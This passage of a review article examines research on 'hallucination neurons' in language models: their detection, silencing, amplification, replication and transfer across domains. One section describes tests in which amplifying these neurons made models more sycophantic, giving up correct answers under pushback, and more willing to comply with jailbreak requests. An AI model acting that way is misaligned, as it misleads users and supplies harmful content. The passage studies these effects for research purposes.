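| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The study reports the size of each set only as a rounded share of all neurons, between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand. The numbers in the table are these shares multiplied by the sizes of the models. Some of these model sizes appear in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) and in a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Rounding makes the sizes of the smallest sets uncertain. For Mistral Small, 0.01 per thousand could mean anywhere from about 7 to about 20 of its 1.3 million neurons.

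H-Neurons classified answers more accurately than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On TriviaQA the difference was 14 to 20 percentage points, and in Llama 3.1 8B about nine neurons out of 459,000 were enough to classify 70.1% of answers correctly.

In Llama 3.3 70B, about 23 neurons picked at random from 2.3 million reached 68.4% on TriviaQA, achieving more than half of the H-Neurons' improvement over guessing. In the other models, random neurons achieved between 30% and 45% of that improvement. Information about whether an answer is false therefore seems to be spread widely through these networks, and the regression finds neurons where it is unusually easy to read.

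Random neurons are also an easy baseline to beat, and beating them does not show that the chosen set is unique. A more demanding test of a practical detector would compare it with a simpler warning sign, such as the model assigning a low probability to its own answer, but Gao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

The results for questions about invented things vary most. The detector identified 96.7% of cases correctly in Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, worse than both its random control and guessing. In Mistral 7B, the H-Neurons reached 91.1%, but random neurons also reached 80.9%. Random neurons may do well there because faithful replies to such questions are presumably refusals or corrections, which use very different words from a confident answer, and many neurons might respond to that difference. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 240 random neurons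 in Gemma 3 27B reached only 58.2%.

The invented things are still useful despite this problem. A model cannot have learned a mistaken fact about a medicine that someone has just made up, so a confident answer about it is more clearly an invention than a wrong answer to a trivia question. All the subjects are also equally unfamiliar, which makes it harder for the detector to succeed just by recognising obscure ones. The high scores in most models suggest that H-Neurons track more than difficulty, though part of what they track may be whether the model answers or declines.

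Accuracy on a balanced test overstates how useful a detector would be when most answers are true. The detector for Gemma 3 27B was right 83.6% of the time overall on TriviaQA. Suppose it were equally accurate on true and false answers, and the model gave 1,000 answers, of which 200 were false. The detector would flag about 167 of the false answers, but also about 131 of the 800 true ones, so 44% of its warnings would be false alarms.

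The detectors lost some accuracy on biomedical questions but remained well above chance. They may work less well across more distant subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 when detectors are tested on the subject they were trained on, and 0.563 when they are tested on a different one.

### Amplifying and silencing H-Neurons

To find out whether H-Neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They show that a neuron's CETT score then changes almost in proportion. In the earlier example, doubling the activation increases the length of the neuron's output from 0.6 to 1.2. Even if this output points in the same direction as the rest of the layer's, the layer's output grows only from 12 to 12.6, so the score nearly doubles, from 0.05 to about 0.095. The factor therefore controls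 how much one neuron contributes to its layer, but researchers can't use it to predict what the model will do, especially when they scale many neurons in different layers at once.

The researchers measured four kinds of behaviour and called the rate of each one "compliance".

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
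| FaithEval | A passage containing made-up information, and a question about it | Giving the answer found in the passage |
| Sycophancy | A challenge to its answer: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request in a form designed to bypass safety training | Providing harmful information |

The jailbreak test had 390 requests covering 13 kinds of harm. GPT-4o judged the replies in this test and in FalseQA, while replies in the other two tests were mainly checked automatically against an answer key.

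Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. These figures are presumably percentage points per unit of the factor, since the study plots compliance in per cent. If the relationship were linear, silencing the neurons would reduce compliance by only two or three points on average, and tripling their activations would increase it by five or six. The changes may be larger in particular models and tests, but the averages do not suggest that H-Neurons turn compliance on or off.

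Gao and colleagues interpret the difference in slopes as a sign that larger models are more robust to this kind of interference. But each group has only three models, and the researchers scaled a different share of neurons in each model, averaging about 0.16 per thousand in the smaller models and 0.07 per thousand in the larger ones. The smaller models may have reacted more strongly partly because a larger share of their neurons was scaled.

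Compliance also fluctuated or temporarily fell in some models at intermediate factors on FalseQA and the jailbreak test. In Gemma 3 4B, sycophancy rose with the factor and then fell. The researchers suggest that strong amplification causes these changes by producing unusual internal states. That is plausible, but it also makes the upward trends harder to interpret, since a model in an unusual state may give way to a user because it is malfunctioning rather than because the neurons normally promote agreement.

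Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control for detection, but report no such control for scaling. The trend is consistent across four tests and six models, so it is unlikely to be pure accident, but without the control it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to H-Neurons. Cavus and colleagues added such a control when they repeated the study on a smaller scale.

None of the four tests measures how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question, which is the behaviour that H-Neurons predict. FalseQA comes closest, but its questions contain errors for the model to correct. The scaling results are therefore more about related behaviours than about hallucination itself.

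### The over-compliance hypothesis

Gao and colleagues chose these tests because of a hypothesis about why models hallucinate. A common explanation is that models make risky guesses because guessing improves their measured accuracy. The researchers see guessing as one form of what they call over-compliance, a broader tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truthfulness, safety or integrity. They compare a model that answers an unanswerable question to a person who lies to meet other people's expectations.

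The hypothesis predicts that scaling the neurons will affect the results of all four tests. This prediction could easily have failed, because the neurons were identified using trivia questions, in which no user insists on a wrong answer or asks for anything harmful. If the neurons were specific to factual recall, scaling them should have had little effect on refusals or on a model's willingness to defend its answer. An effect on all four tests would connect hallucination and sycophancy, which researchers usually study separately.

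But the same pattern could have explanations other than a tendency to please the user. To avoid "compliance" in these tests, a model usually has to correct a premise, stand by an answer or refuse a request. Assistants learn much of this behaviour late in training, and an intervention that weakened it in general would raise several of the scores at once. The neurons might also promote direct answers of any kind.

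FaithEval is a particularly doubtful measure of over-compliance. The test gives the model a passage containing false information and asks it to answer from that passage. A model that gives the passage's answer has done what the user asked, and the benchmark counts that answer as correct. The H-Neurons study uses the same accuracy figure but treats a higher value as worse. That may be reasonable if one thinks the model should object to the false information, but the score cannot distinguish uncritical acceptance from careful reading.

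To show that the neurons control *over*-compliance, researchers would also need to measure appropriate compliance. If silencing the neurons made a model dispute true premises, ignore accurate passages and refuse harmless requests, they would be better described as neurons for compliance in general. Gao and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They say that H-Neurons "causally control" over-compliance, but concede in their discussion that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control. They add that a practical method would have to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

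### Evidence for an origin in pre-training

Pre-training teaches a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. If H-Neurons came from post-training, changing that stage might prevent them from forming. Gao and colleagues argue from two kinds of evidence that they are already present in the base model.

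For the first, the researchers applied the detectors they had trained on the six assistants to the corresponding base models without retraining. Base models continue text rather than answer questions, so they added "Answer:" after each question and stopped the model at the end of the line. They used AUROC, which needs no cutoff between true and false, because post-training can change the typical size of activations and make the original cutoff unreliable.

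The detectors scored above chance (0.5) for all six base models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and the two Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA. The detectors' weights had never been fitted to a base model, so the relationship between H-Neurons and false answers must exist at least partly before post-training. But the base-model scores were compared only with chance. Random neurons also beat chance in the assistants, and might well have done so in the base models, so the result doesn't show that H-Neurons predict false answers better than random neurons before post-training.

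The other evidence concerns how much post-training changed each neuron's weights. The researchers compared the weights before and after using

Δ = 1 − cos(w_before, w_after)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Δ is 0 if the vector still points in exactly the same direction and 1 if it has turned through a right angle. They computed Δ for each neuron's row of W_up and its column of W_down, put the two on a common scale, averaged them and ranked all the neurons from most changed to least changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical neuron would have a rank of 0.5, and a higher rank means less change.

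In Mistral Small, the H-Neurons had an average rank of about 0.97, so post-training had barely altered their direction. The average was above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, a statistically significant but perhaps only modest difference from 0.5. Gao and colleagues call this "parameter inertia" and conclude that standard post-training largely preserves the mechanisms behind hallucination.

The measure leaves out W_gate, although that matrix also helps determine a neuron's activation. It can also miss changes in what a neuron does, because the neuron's inputs may change even if its own weights do not. A given change also alters the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, and neurons with long output columns tend to have high CETT scores. If the regression tended to select such neurons, they would appear unusually stable whether or not they were related to hallucination.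 Comparing H-Neurons with other neurons whose output columns have similar lengths would test for this bias.

Gao and colleagues attribute the neurons' early origin to next-token prediction, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. A base model that lacks a fact must still produce some text after "The bridge opened in", and a plausible year fits better than most alternatives. This explains guessing well, but it is less clear why the same neurons would carry a tendency to please users, since a base model has not yet been trained to assist them. The two ideas are compatible if pre-training produces neurons that promote answering, and post-training builds refusal and correction in opposition to them. Over-compliance would then result from how the neurons interact with later training, rather than from something they already encoded in the base model.

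## Repeating the hallucination-neuron study on other data and domains

Gao and colleagues trained their detectors on trivia questions and tested them mainly on other short factual questions. Two groups have since repeated the work. Cavus and colleagues used similar questions and one of the same models, and checked whether repeated searches would pick the same neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi checked whether a detector trained on one subject works on distant ones such as law, finance or code.

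### Detection in Gemma and MedGemma

Cavus and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model with the same number of layers and neurons. They took 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They applied the original study's ten-answer filter and L1-penalised regression, but selected neurons separately for each set of questions. The table also gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on true answers and on false answers.

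| Model | Questions | Neurons selected | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 | 0.532 |

Every detector beat chance, although the one for MedGemma on NQ-Open barely did so in balanced accuracy. Cavus and colleagues say that their margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed those in the original study, but the two margins are different quantities. Theirs is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original is the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, when the figures come from Gemma 3 4B.

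A fairer comparison uses only detectors trained on Gemma's TriviaQA answers. The original detector, with about 35 neurons, classified 76.9% of answers correctly on TriviaQA, 71.0% on BioASQ and 70.7% on NQ-Open. The new detector, with nine neurons, had balanced accuracies of 71.2% on TriviaQA, 78.1% on BioASQ and 65.3% on NQ-Open. The replication therefore detected hallucinations about as well as the original study, with about a quarter of the neurons.

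Cavus and colleagues changed the method in two ways that affect how their neurons should be interpreted. They counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded them. A model that replied "I don't know" ten times would therefore go into the hallucination group, and the detector may partly be recognising refusals. They also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, not only those with positive weights as Gao and colleagues did, so the new sets may include neurons that are more active when the answer is correct.

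### Why each search finds different neurons

With an L1 penalty, a trivial difference can determine which of two nearly identical neurons the regression keeps. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same score, and the regression predicts best when their weights add up to 2. It could give A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0, do the reverse, or give each a weight of 1. All three options give the same predictions and the same penalty, 2λ. Now suppose B's scores are all 1% higher than A's. A weight of 1.98 on B gives the same predictions as a weight of 2 on A, at a slightly lower penalty, so the regression gives all the weight to B and drops A. In another sample of questions, A's scores might be slightly higher, and the regression would drop B instead. An L2 penalty would be 4λ with all the weight on one neuron but only 2λ with an even split, so both neurons would stay in the detector.

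Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for studies that select neurons in this way. The first three test for the problem just described by measuring whether each selected neuron correlates closely with an unselected one, whether resampling the data changes the selection, and whether an L2 detector ranks the same neurons highly. Of the other two, one compares silencing the selected neurons with a random control, and the other compares the neurons selected on different data. The table gives the results of the first three checks for Gemma 3 4B. Their TriviaQA results come from a repeat run that selected ten neurons rather than nine.

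| Questions | Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Average Jaccard similarity across five resamples | Neurons also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

Nineteen of the 22 neurons had a close substitute that the regression had left out, so the selected neurons are not the only ones that carry the signal. A Jaccard similarity of 0.47 means that two sets of ten would share about six neurons. Cavus and colleagues had suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a stable selection should score at least 0.7. They do not report how many randomly chosen neurons have equally close substitutes, so the correlations between neurons and their substitutes may be a general feature of the model rather than specific to H-Neurons.

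Resampling leaves out some questions, which might explain part of the instability. But Vaddi and Vaddi found similar instability when they retrained each detector with different random seeds. Over 60 detectors, the Jaccard similarity averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.351 to 0.640. They take this overlap as a sign that the neurons reflect a genuine signal rather than an accident of the random seed. The overlap is far above chance, but two sets of equal size with the average similarity share only 64% of their neurons.

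The choice of neurons also depends on the token position at which researchers measure them. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons of four models at different token positions by how well each neuron alone separated true from false medical answers. The top 50 neurons at each position barely overlapped with those at the others, with a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.032. Yet the activations of the top 500 neurons arranged the examples in much the same way at each position, scoring at least 0.86 on a similarity measure from 0 to 1. Much the same information seems to be available at each position, but in different neurons.

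Cavus and colleagues selected ten neurons on TriviaQA and eight on BioASQ, and four neurons were in both sets. The sets contain 14 different neurons in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/14, or 0.286. This overlap is more impressive than it looks, because even repeated selections on TriviaQA alone reach only 0.47. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from Gemma's 348,160 neurons, would almost never share a neuron. The random comparison assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, but neurons with unusually large or variable scores may be more likely to appear whatever the detector predicts.

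The TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one neuron, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 recurred most often, appearing in Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets and in MedGemma's BioASQ set. Cavus and colleagues suggest silencing it on its own in future work, but they warn that it may merely represent a cluster of correlated neurons.

If so many neurons carry the signal, a large enough random set should work too. Vankadaru and colleagues found that selection helped mainly with fewer than about 50 neurons, and that random sets caught up at around 300. With 500 random neurons from one layer, the AUROC ranged from 0.763 to 0.859 across the four models, compared with 0.767 to 0.863 for their best detectors. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found similar results for general knowledge, using neurons from all layers. On TriviaQA, their selected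 neurons beat random neurons from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256, most clearly in the smallest sets. On CounterFact, a collection of simple facts that they had used to select the neurons, sets of several thousand random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones, so selection makes a detector smaller but does not find information that other neurons lack.

Researchers can make the selection more reproducible. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons that predict errors in academic references written by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They combined the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits. When they shuffled the true and false labels, no neuron met this threshold. With the real labels, they found between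 30 and 224 of the model's roughly 1.77 million neurons with positive weights for each part of a reference, such as its title or authors. But this procedure does not guarantee that the selected neurons are the only ones that predict errors. If two interchangeable neurons each appeared in half the fits, it would drop both.

### Silencing the selected neurons

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the neurons they identified affect how accurately the model answers. They silenced the neurons or doubled their activations, using 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. As a control, they used random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

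| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons silenced | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random control | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Silencing the selected neurons in Gemma reduced the number of correct answers by 12 in 500 on average, and silencing random neurons reduced it by 7. Cavus and colleagues report that the drop in accuracy from silencing the selected neurons, from 0.496 to 0.472, is statistically significant (p < 0.001). They used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one version of a model gets right and the other gets wrong. They conclude that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random ones, but the test cannot show this because it compares the silenced model with the unaltered one. In MedGemma, silencing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much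 as silencing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction.

The direction of the effect is also odd. If the neurons caused false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy, but it lowered accuracy in both models. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, which suggests that any disturbance to these neurons does slight damage. The sets may also include neurons with negative weights, which are more active during correct answers and might help produce them. Silencing may also have made the models more cautious, which would lower accuracy because refusals counted as wrong. Cavus and colleagues did not measure whether the models' other abilities suffered, and they call measuring this the most important next step.

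Cavus and colleagues present the result as support for Gao and colleagues' claim of causal control, but that claim was about over-compliance rather than factual accuracy. They also used a fixed penalty, so they lacked the original study's safeguard against selecting neurons that the model needs to answer trivia.

Other attempts to change factual accuracy have mostly had no detectable effect. Vaddi and Vaddi silenced their selected neurons in three models, using 200 questions per subject. Silencing the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was significant. Vankadaru and colleagues compared targeted interventions with controls in 16 combinations of model and dataset, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Some combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated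 answers, so those tests could have missed a modest effect.

Chen and colleagues found that silencing their title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and silencing their author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Each condition involved only about 100 references, so these gains amount to six or seven references each. Silencing the venue neurons made venues less accurate. As a control, they silenced the same number of random neurons, which lowered title accuracy to 59.9%. It is hard to see why silencing a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million should do so much harm, and Vaddi and Vaddi saw almost no change when they silenced random neurons. The difference between selected and random neurons across the five parts of a reference fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

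Amplification had a much larger effect. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the activations of the title neurons by four, title accuracy fell to 4.7%. But author accuracy also fell to zero, and year accuracy fell from 48.5% to 10.6%, so the intervention damaged the model's recall of references in general.

### Transfer to law, finance, ethics and code

Vaddi and Vaddi trained detectors on six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every detector on every subject. Average AUROC fell from 0.783 on the training subject to 0.563 on the others. They describe this as a loss of about 28%, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the detectors lost about 78% of their advantage over guessing. AUROC fell in all five models, by 0.160 to 0.294. In the table, rows are training subjects and columns are test subjects, with results averaged over the models.

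| Training subject | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
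| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different populations of hallucination neurons, but most of the detectors are better described as detectors of errors than of hallucinations. Only the general questions, which come from TriviaQA, require an answer in the model's own words. The legal and science questions are multiple choice. The other tasks are to label a financial sentence as positive, negative or neutral, to judge whether an action is morally acceptable, and to decide whether a program has a security flaw. A model that labels a financial sentence "neutral" instead of "positive" has made a mistake but has not invented a fact.

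Vaddi and Vaddi also measure a neuron's contribution differently from the original study. They multiply the activation by the length of the neuron's output column, which gives z_j‖d_j‖, but do not divide by the length of the whole layer's output. They also keep the sign of the activation. If layers produce larger outputs on some kinds of prompt than on others, the scores will shift from task to task and transfer may be worse. This is probably not the main problem, since Vankadaru and colleagues found that raw activations and CETT scores nearly always gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other, but they did not compare the two measures on subjects as different as law and code.

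Transfer was best between law and science, especially in Mistral 7B, where it reached 0.873 in one direction and 0.845 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects depend on structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these were the only two multiple-choice tests, with five options in the legal test and four in the science test.

The medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues helps separate the effect of subject matter from that of question format. Two of their datasets consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two come from PubMedQA, which asks mainly yes-or-no questions about research papers. The AUROCs below are averages of their results for detectors tested on a different dataset from the one used in training.

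| Model | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.52 | 0.50 |

All the questions are medical, but in three of the four models the detectors transferred clearly better between datasets with the same format. Those datasets also share a type of source, with one pair drawn from exams and the other from research papers. Still, a detector can fail on new questions even when the subject stays the same.

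Some of the detectors in Vaddi and Vaddi's study did worse than guessing on a new subject. The lowest AUROC, 0.210, came from a Nemotron detector trained on code and tested on only 66 questions about moral judgements. That detector was weak even on code, at 0.563. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons predict errors in one subject and correct answers in the other. This could happen without any neuron having a special role in hallucination. Suppose a detector responds only to whether the model answers "yes". If the model says "yes" in 80% of its wrong answers about code and 40% of its correct ones, the detector's AUROC on code is 0.70. If the percentages are reversed for moral questions, its AUROC there is 0.30.

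A change in wording can cause similar reversals in simpler tests of truthfulness. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes classifiers from a model's early layers that separate true from false statements almost perfectly. When the statements contain "not", some of these classifiers get nearly every one backwards. Classifiers from the middle layers work well on statements with and without "not".

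Transfer worked better in Cavus and colleagues' study because the three sets of questions are so similar. All three ask the model to state a fact in its own words, so a wrong answer usually reflects a failure to recall something. A detector that responds to signs of failed recall could work on all three but be of little use for judging the tone of a financial sentence. For Gemma 3 4B, the detector trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open detector reached 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the NQ-Open and BioASQ detectors shared no neurons. Transfer can also fail when neurons are shared, so poor transfer does not prove that two subjects depend on different neurons.

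Transfer was uneven even between sets of factual questions. The BioASQ detector had an AUROC of 0.969 on its own questions but only 0.626 on TriviaQA, so it ranked TriviaQA answers only slightly better than chance. With the cutoff learned on BioASQ, it separated true TriviaQA answers from false ones about as well as guessing (balanced accuracy 0.502). *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for classifiers that detect hallucinations from a second model's internal activity. On a new dataset, they scored 0.837–0.943 on question answering but only 0.643–0.704 on summaries, even though their training data had included summaries.

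Format and subject cannot explain every failure. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on Qwen's internal activity to detect errors in each part of a reference. Each classifier scored between 0.812 and 0.922 on the part it was trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on other parts. A classifier that could detect a false author list was therefore almost useless for detecting a false title in the same reference.

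A detector can also fail because its weights are wrong for the new task, even if its neurons are still informative. Vaddi and Vaddi, like Cavus and colleagues, tested each detector on new questions without changing its weights. Derogar Odolou and colleagues instead selected neurons on CounterFact and retrained only the weights for each new dataset. On TriviaQA, a detector using 16 of these neurons did better than one using the whole residual stream at the last layer. Retraining the weights on legal or financial questions, while keeping the neurons chosen on trivia, would show how much of the failure in Vaddi and Vaddi's study comes from the neurons rather than the weights.

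Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, give another reason for caution. They found that classifiers trained on one kind of falsehood sometimes failed on another, but a single classifier trained on all the kinds did well on each. There must therefore have been a signal common to every kind that training on one kind had not isolated. Similarly, if a local clue predicts errors in legal questions as well as a general one does, a detector trained only on legal questions may rely on the local one. Ying and colleagues used the residual stream rather than a few selected neurons, so their result doesn't show whether a small set of neurons could detect false answers across all six of Vaddi and Vaddi's subjects.

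## Silencing and amplifying neurons tied to truthful answers and sycophancy

In most cases, accuracy barely changed when researchers silenced the neurons that best predict false answers. They had selected those neurons because their activity correlates with false answers, whereas two other studies selected neurons by their estimated effect on the reply. Li and colleagues looked for and silenced truth neurons, which raise the probability of a correct answer more than that of an incorrect one. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for neurons that affect whether a model contradicts a mistaken user, and tested both silencing and amplifying them.

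### Finding truth neurons with integrated gradients

Li and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite popular misconceptions. One is about what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The prompt gives one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order, and tells the model to reply with only the letter. Li and colleagues used this two-option version because a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% of the original multiple-choice version right without using the questions.

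To score each neuron they used integrated gradients, the method behind Dai and colleagues' scores for knowledge neurons, and applied it to the probability of the correct letter. If the activation rises in m equal steps from a baseline a₀ to its actual value a, and g₁ to g_m are the slopes at those steps, the attribution is

(a − a₀)/m × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m)

Suppose the neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2 in four steps, with slopes of 0.10, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The slopes add up to 0.24, so the attribution is 2/4 × 0.24 = 0.12. The neuron therefore raises the probability of the correct letter by about 0.12, for example from 0.60 to 0.72. Using the final slope alone would give 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. Li and colleagues used 20 steps.

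A neuron could get a high score just by making the model more likely to reply with a letter, which would raise the probability of both letters. Li and colleagues therefore computed a second attribution for the incorrect letter and subtracted it from the attribution for the correct one. For a neuron that raises both probabilities, the attributions might be 0.12 for the correct letter and 0.10 for the incorrect one, a difference of 0.02. For a neuron that moves probability from the incorrect letter to the correct one, they might be 0.12 and −0.11, a difference of 0.23.

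This subtraction leaves a more serious ambiguity. To answer such a question, a model has to work out which answer is true and then which letter goes with it. A neuron that helps only to match the answer to its letter also raises the probability of the correct option whenever the model has identified the true answer, so it can score as highly as a neuron that helps with the facts.

Li and colleagues then filtered the candidates, using only questions that the model answered correctly, because a model that answers wrongly may lack the relevant knowledge. They kept a neuron if, on at least 40% of the questions, its difference was at least t% of the largest difference in the same type of layer. Their totals do not separate attention units from MLP neurons, so "units" is a safer word than "neurons" for what they silenced.

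The last filter was a statistical test of whether a neuron's average difference was above zero. Neurons chosen for high scores on some questions will look good on those same questions even if the scores were partly luck, so Li and colleagues selected neurons on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. These precautions apply to the attribution scores, but the silencing experiment appears to use all of TruthfulQA, including the questions used to select the neurons.

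The filter for correct answers also works less well with only two options, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose a model always replies "A" regardless of the question. The filter will keep only the questions whose correct answer is A, and on those questions any neuron that promotes the letter A will look like a truth neuron.

### Results in six models

Li and colleagues measured accuracy ten times for each condition, shuffling the order of the two answers each time. As a control, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen units. The table gives average accuracy on TruthfulQA in per cent.

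| Model | Units silenced | No intervention | Random units silenced | Truth neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.67 | 65.91 | 58.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.55 | 55.47 | 49.90 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.76 | 51.42 | 49.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.15 | 62.10 | 43.31 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.06 | 58.46 | 50.04 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.89 | 61.85 | 49.35 |

Silencing the selected units lowered accuracy in every model, while silencing random units had almost no effect. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by nearly 19 percentage points when Li and colleagues silenced 37 units. Across the six models, the probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 22.1% relative to its original value, which would take a probability of 0.60 down to 0.47.

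All six drops are statistically significant, but the test treats the ten shuffles as independent samples even though they contain the same questions. The test shows that the drop does not depend on the order of the answers, but it gives little evidence about whether other questions would produce the same result. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the drop of 1.4 points is about 11 questions out of 790.

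Li and colleagues also chose the threshold t partly by looking at the result they wanted to measure. They started at 20% and adjusted it by hand for each model until silencing made a noticeable difference without stopping the model from following instructions. The final values ranged from 1% for Qwen2.5 3B to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. This kind of tuning tends to favour thresholds that lower accuracy, and they did not tune the random sets in the same way. The drop in Llama 3.1 8B is large enough that it is hard to attribute to tuning alone, but the drop in OLMo 2 7B is small enough that tuning might account for it. A fairer test would set the threshold on one half of the questions and measure accuracy on the other.

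### Lost truthfulness or a lost ability to choose

With two options, a model that guesses or always gives the same letter scores about 50%. After silencing, four of the six models scored within one point of 50%. They no longer chose the correct letter more often than chance, but a model could score this way while still having the correct answer available. OLMo 2 7B was already at chance before silencing, so its TruthfulQA score had almost no room to fall. It had presumably guessed correctly on many of the questions used to identify its 655 units.

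Choosing the letter is a distinct skill. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, using several models, including the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Li and colleagues used. They used patching to swap activations between two versions of a question with the correct answer in different positions. The choice of letter depended mainly on attention in one to three middle layers, and a few attention heads then made the chosen letter more probable. Li and colleagues' units also cluster in the middle layers, with a smaller concentration later on. Li and colleagues say this pattern agrees with earlier research on truthfulness, but it would also fit units for choosing letters.

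Wiegreffe and colleagues also designed a task that requires this skill and almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. Every model they tested could name the colour without the options, so a wrong letter meant the model had failed to match the answer to its letter. An earlier 7B OLMo model's accuracy on this task jumped from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though the model still did poorly on harder questions.

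Li and colleagues tested their models on two other sets of questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. They turned TriviaQA into another two-option test by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a plausible wrong answer to each question. MMLU is a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, where chance is 25%. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after silencing.

| Model | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
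|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.51 | 62.90 | 62.10 | 62.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.60 | 55.16 | 51.87 | 44.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.07 | 59.46 | 50.81 | 28.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.15 | 62.41 | 61.29 | 53.85 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.39 | 52.09 | 45.21 | 44.73 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 59.09 | 49.88 | 58.68 | 55.73 |

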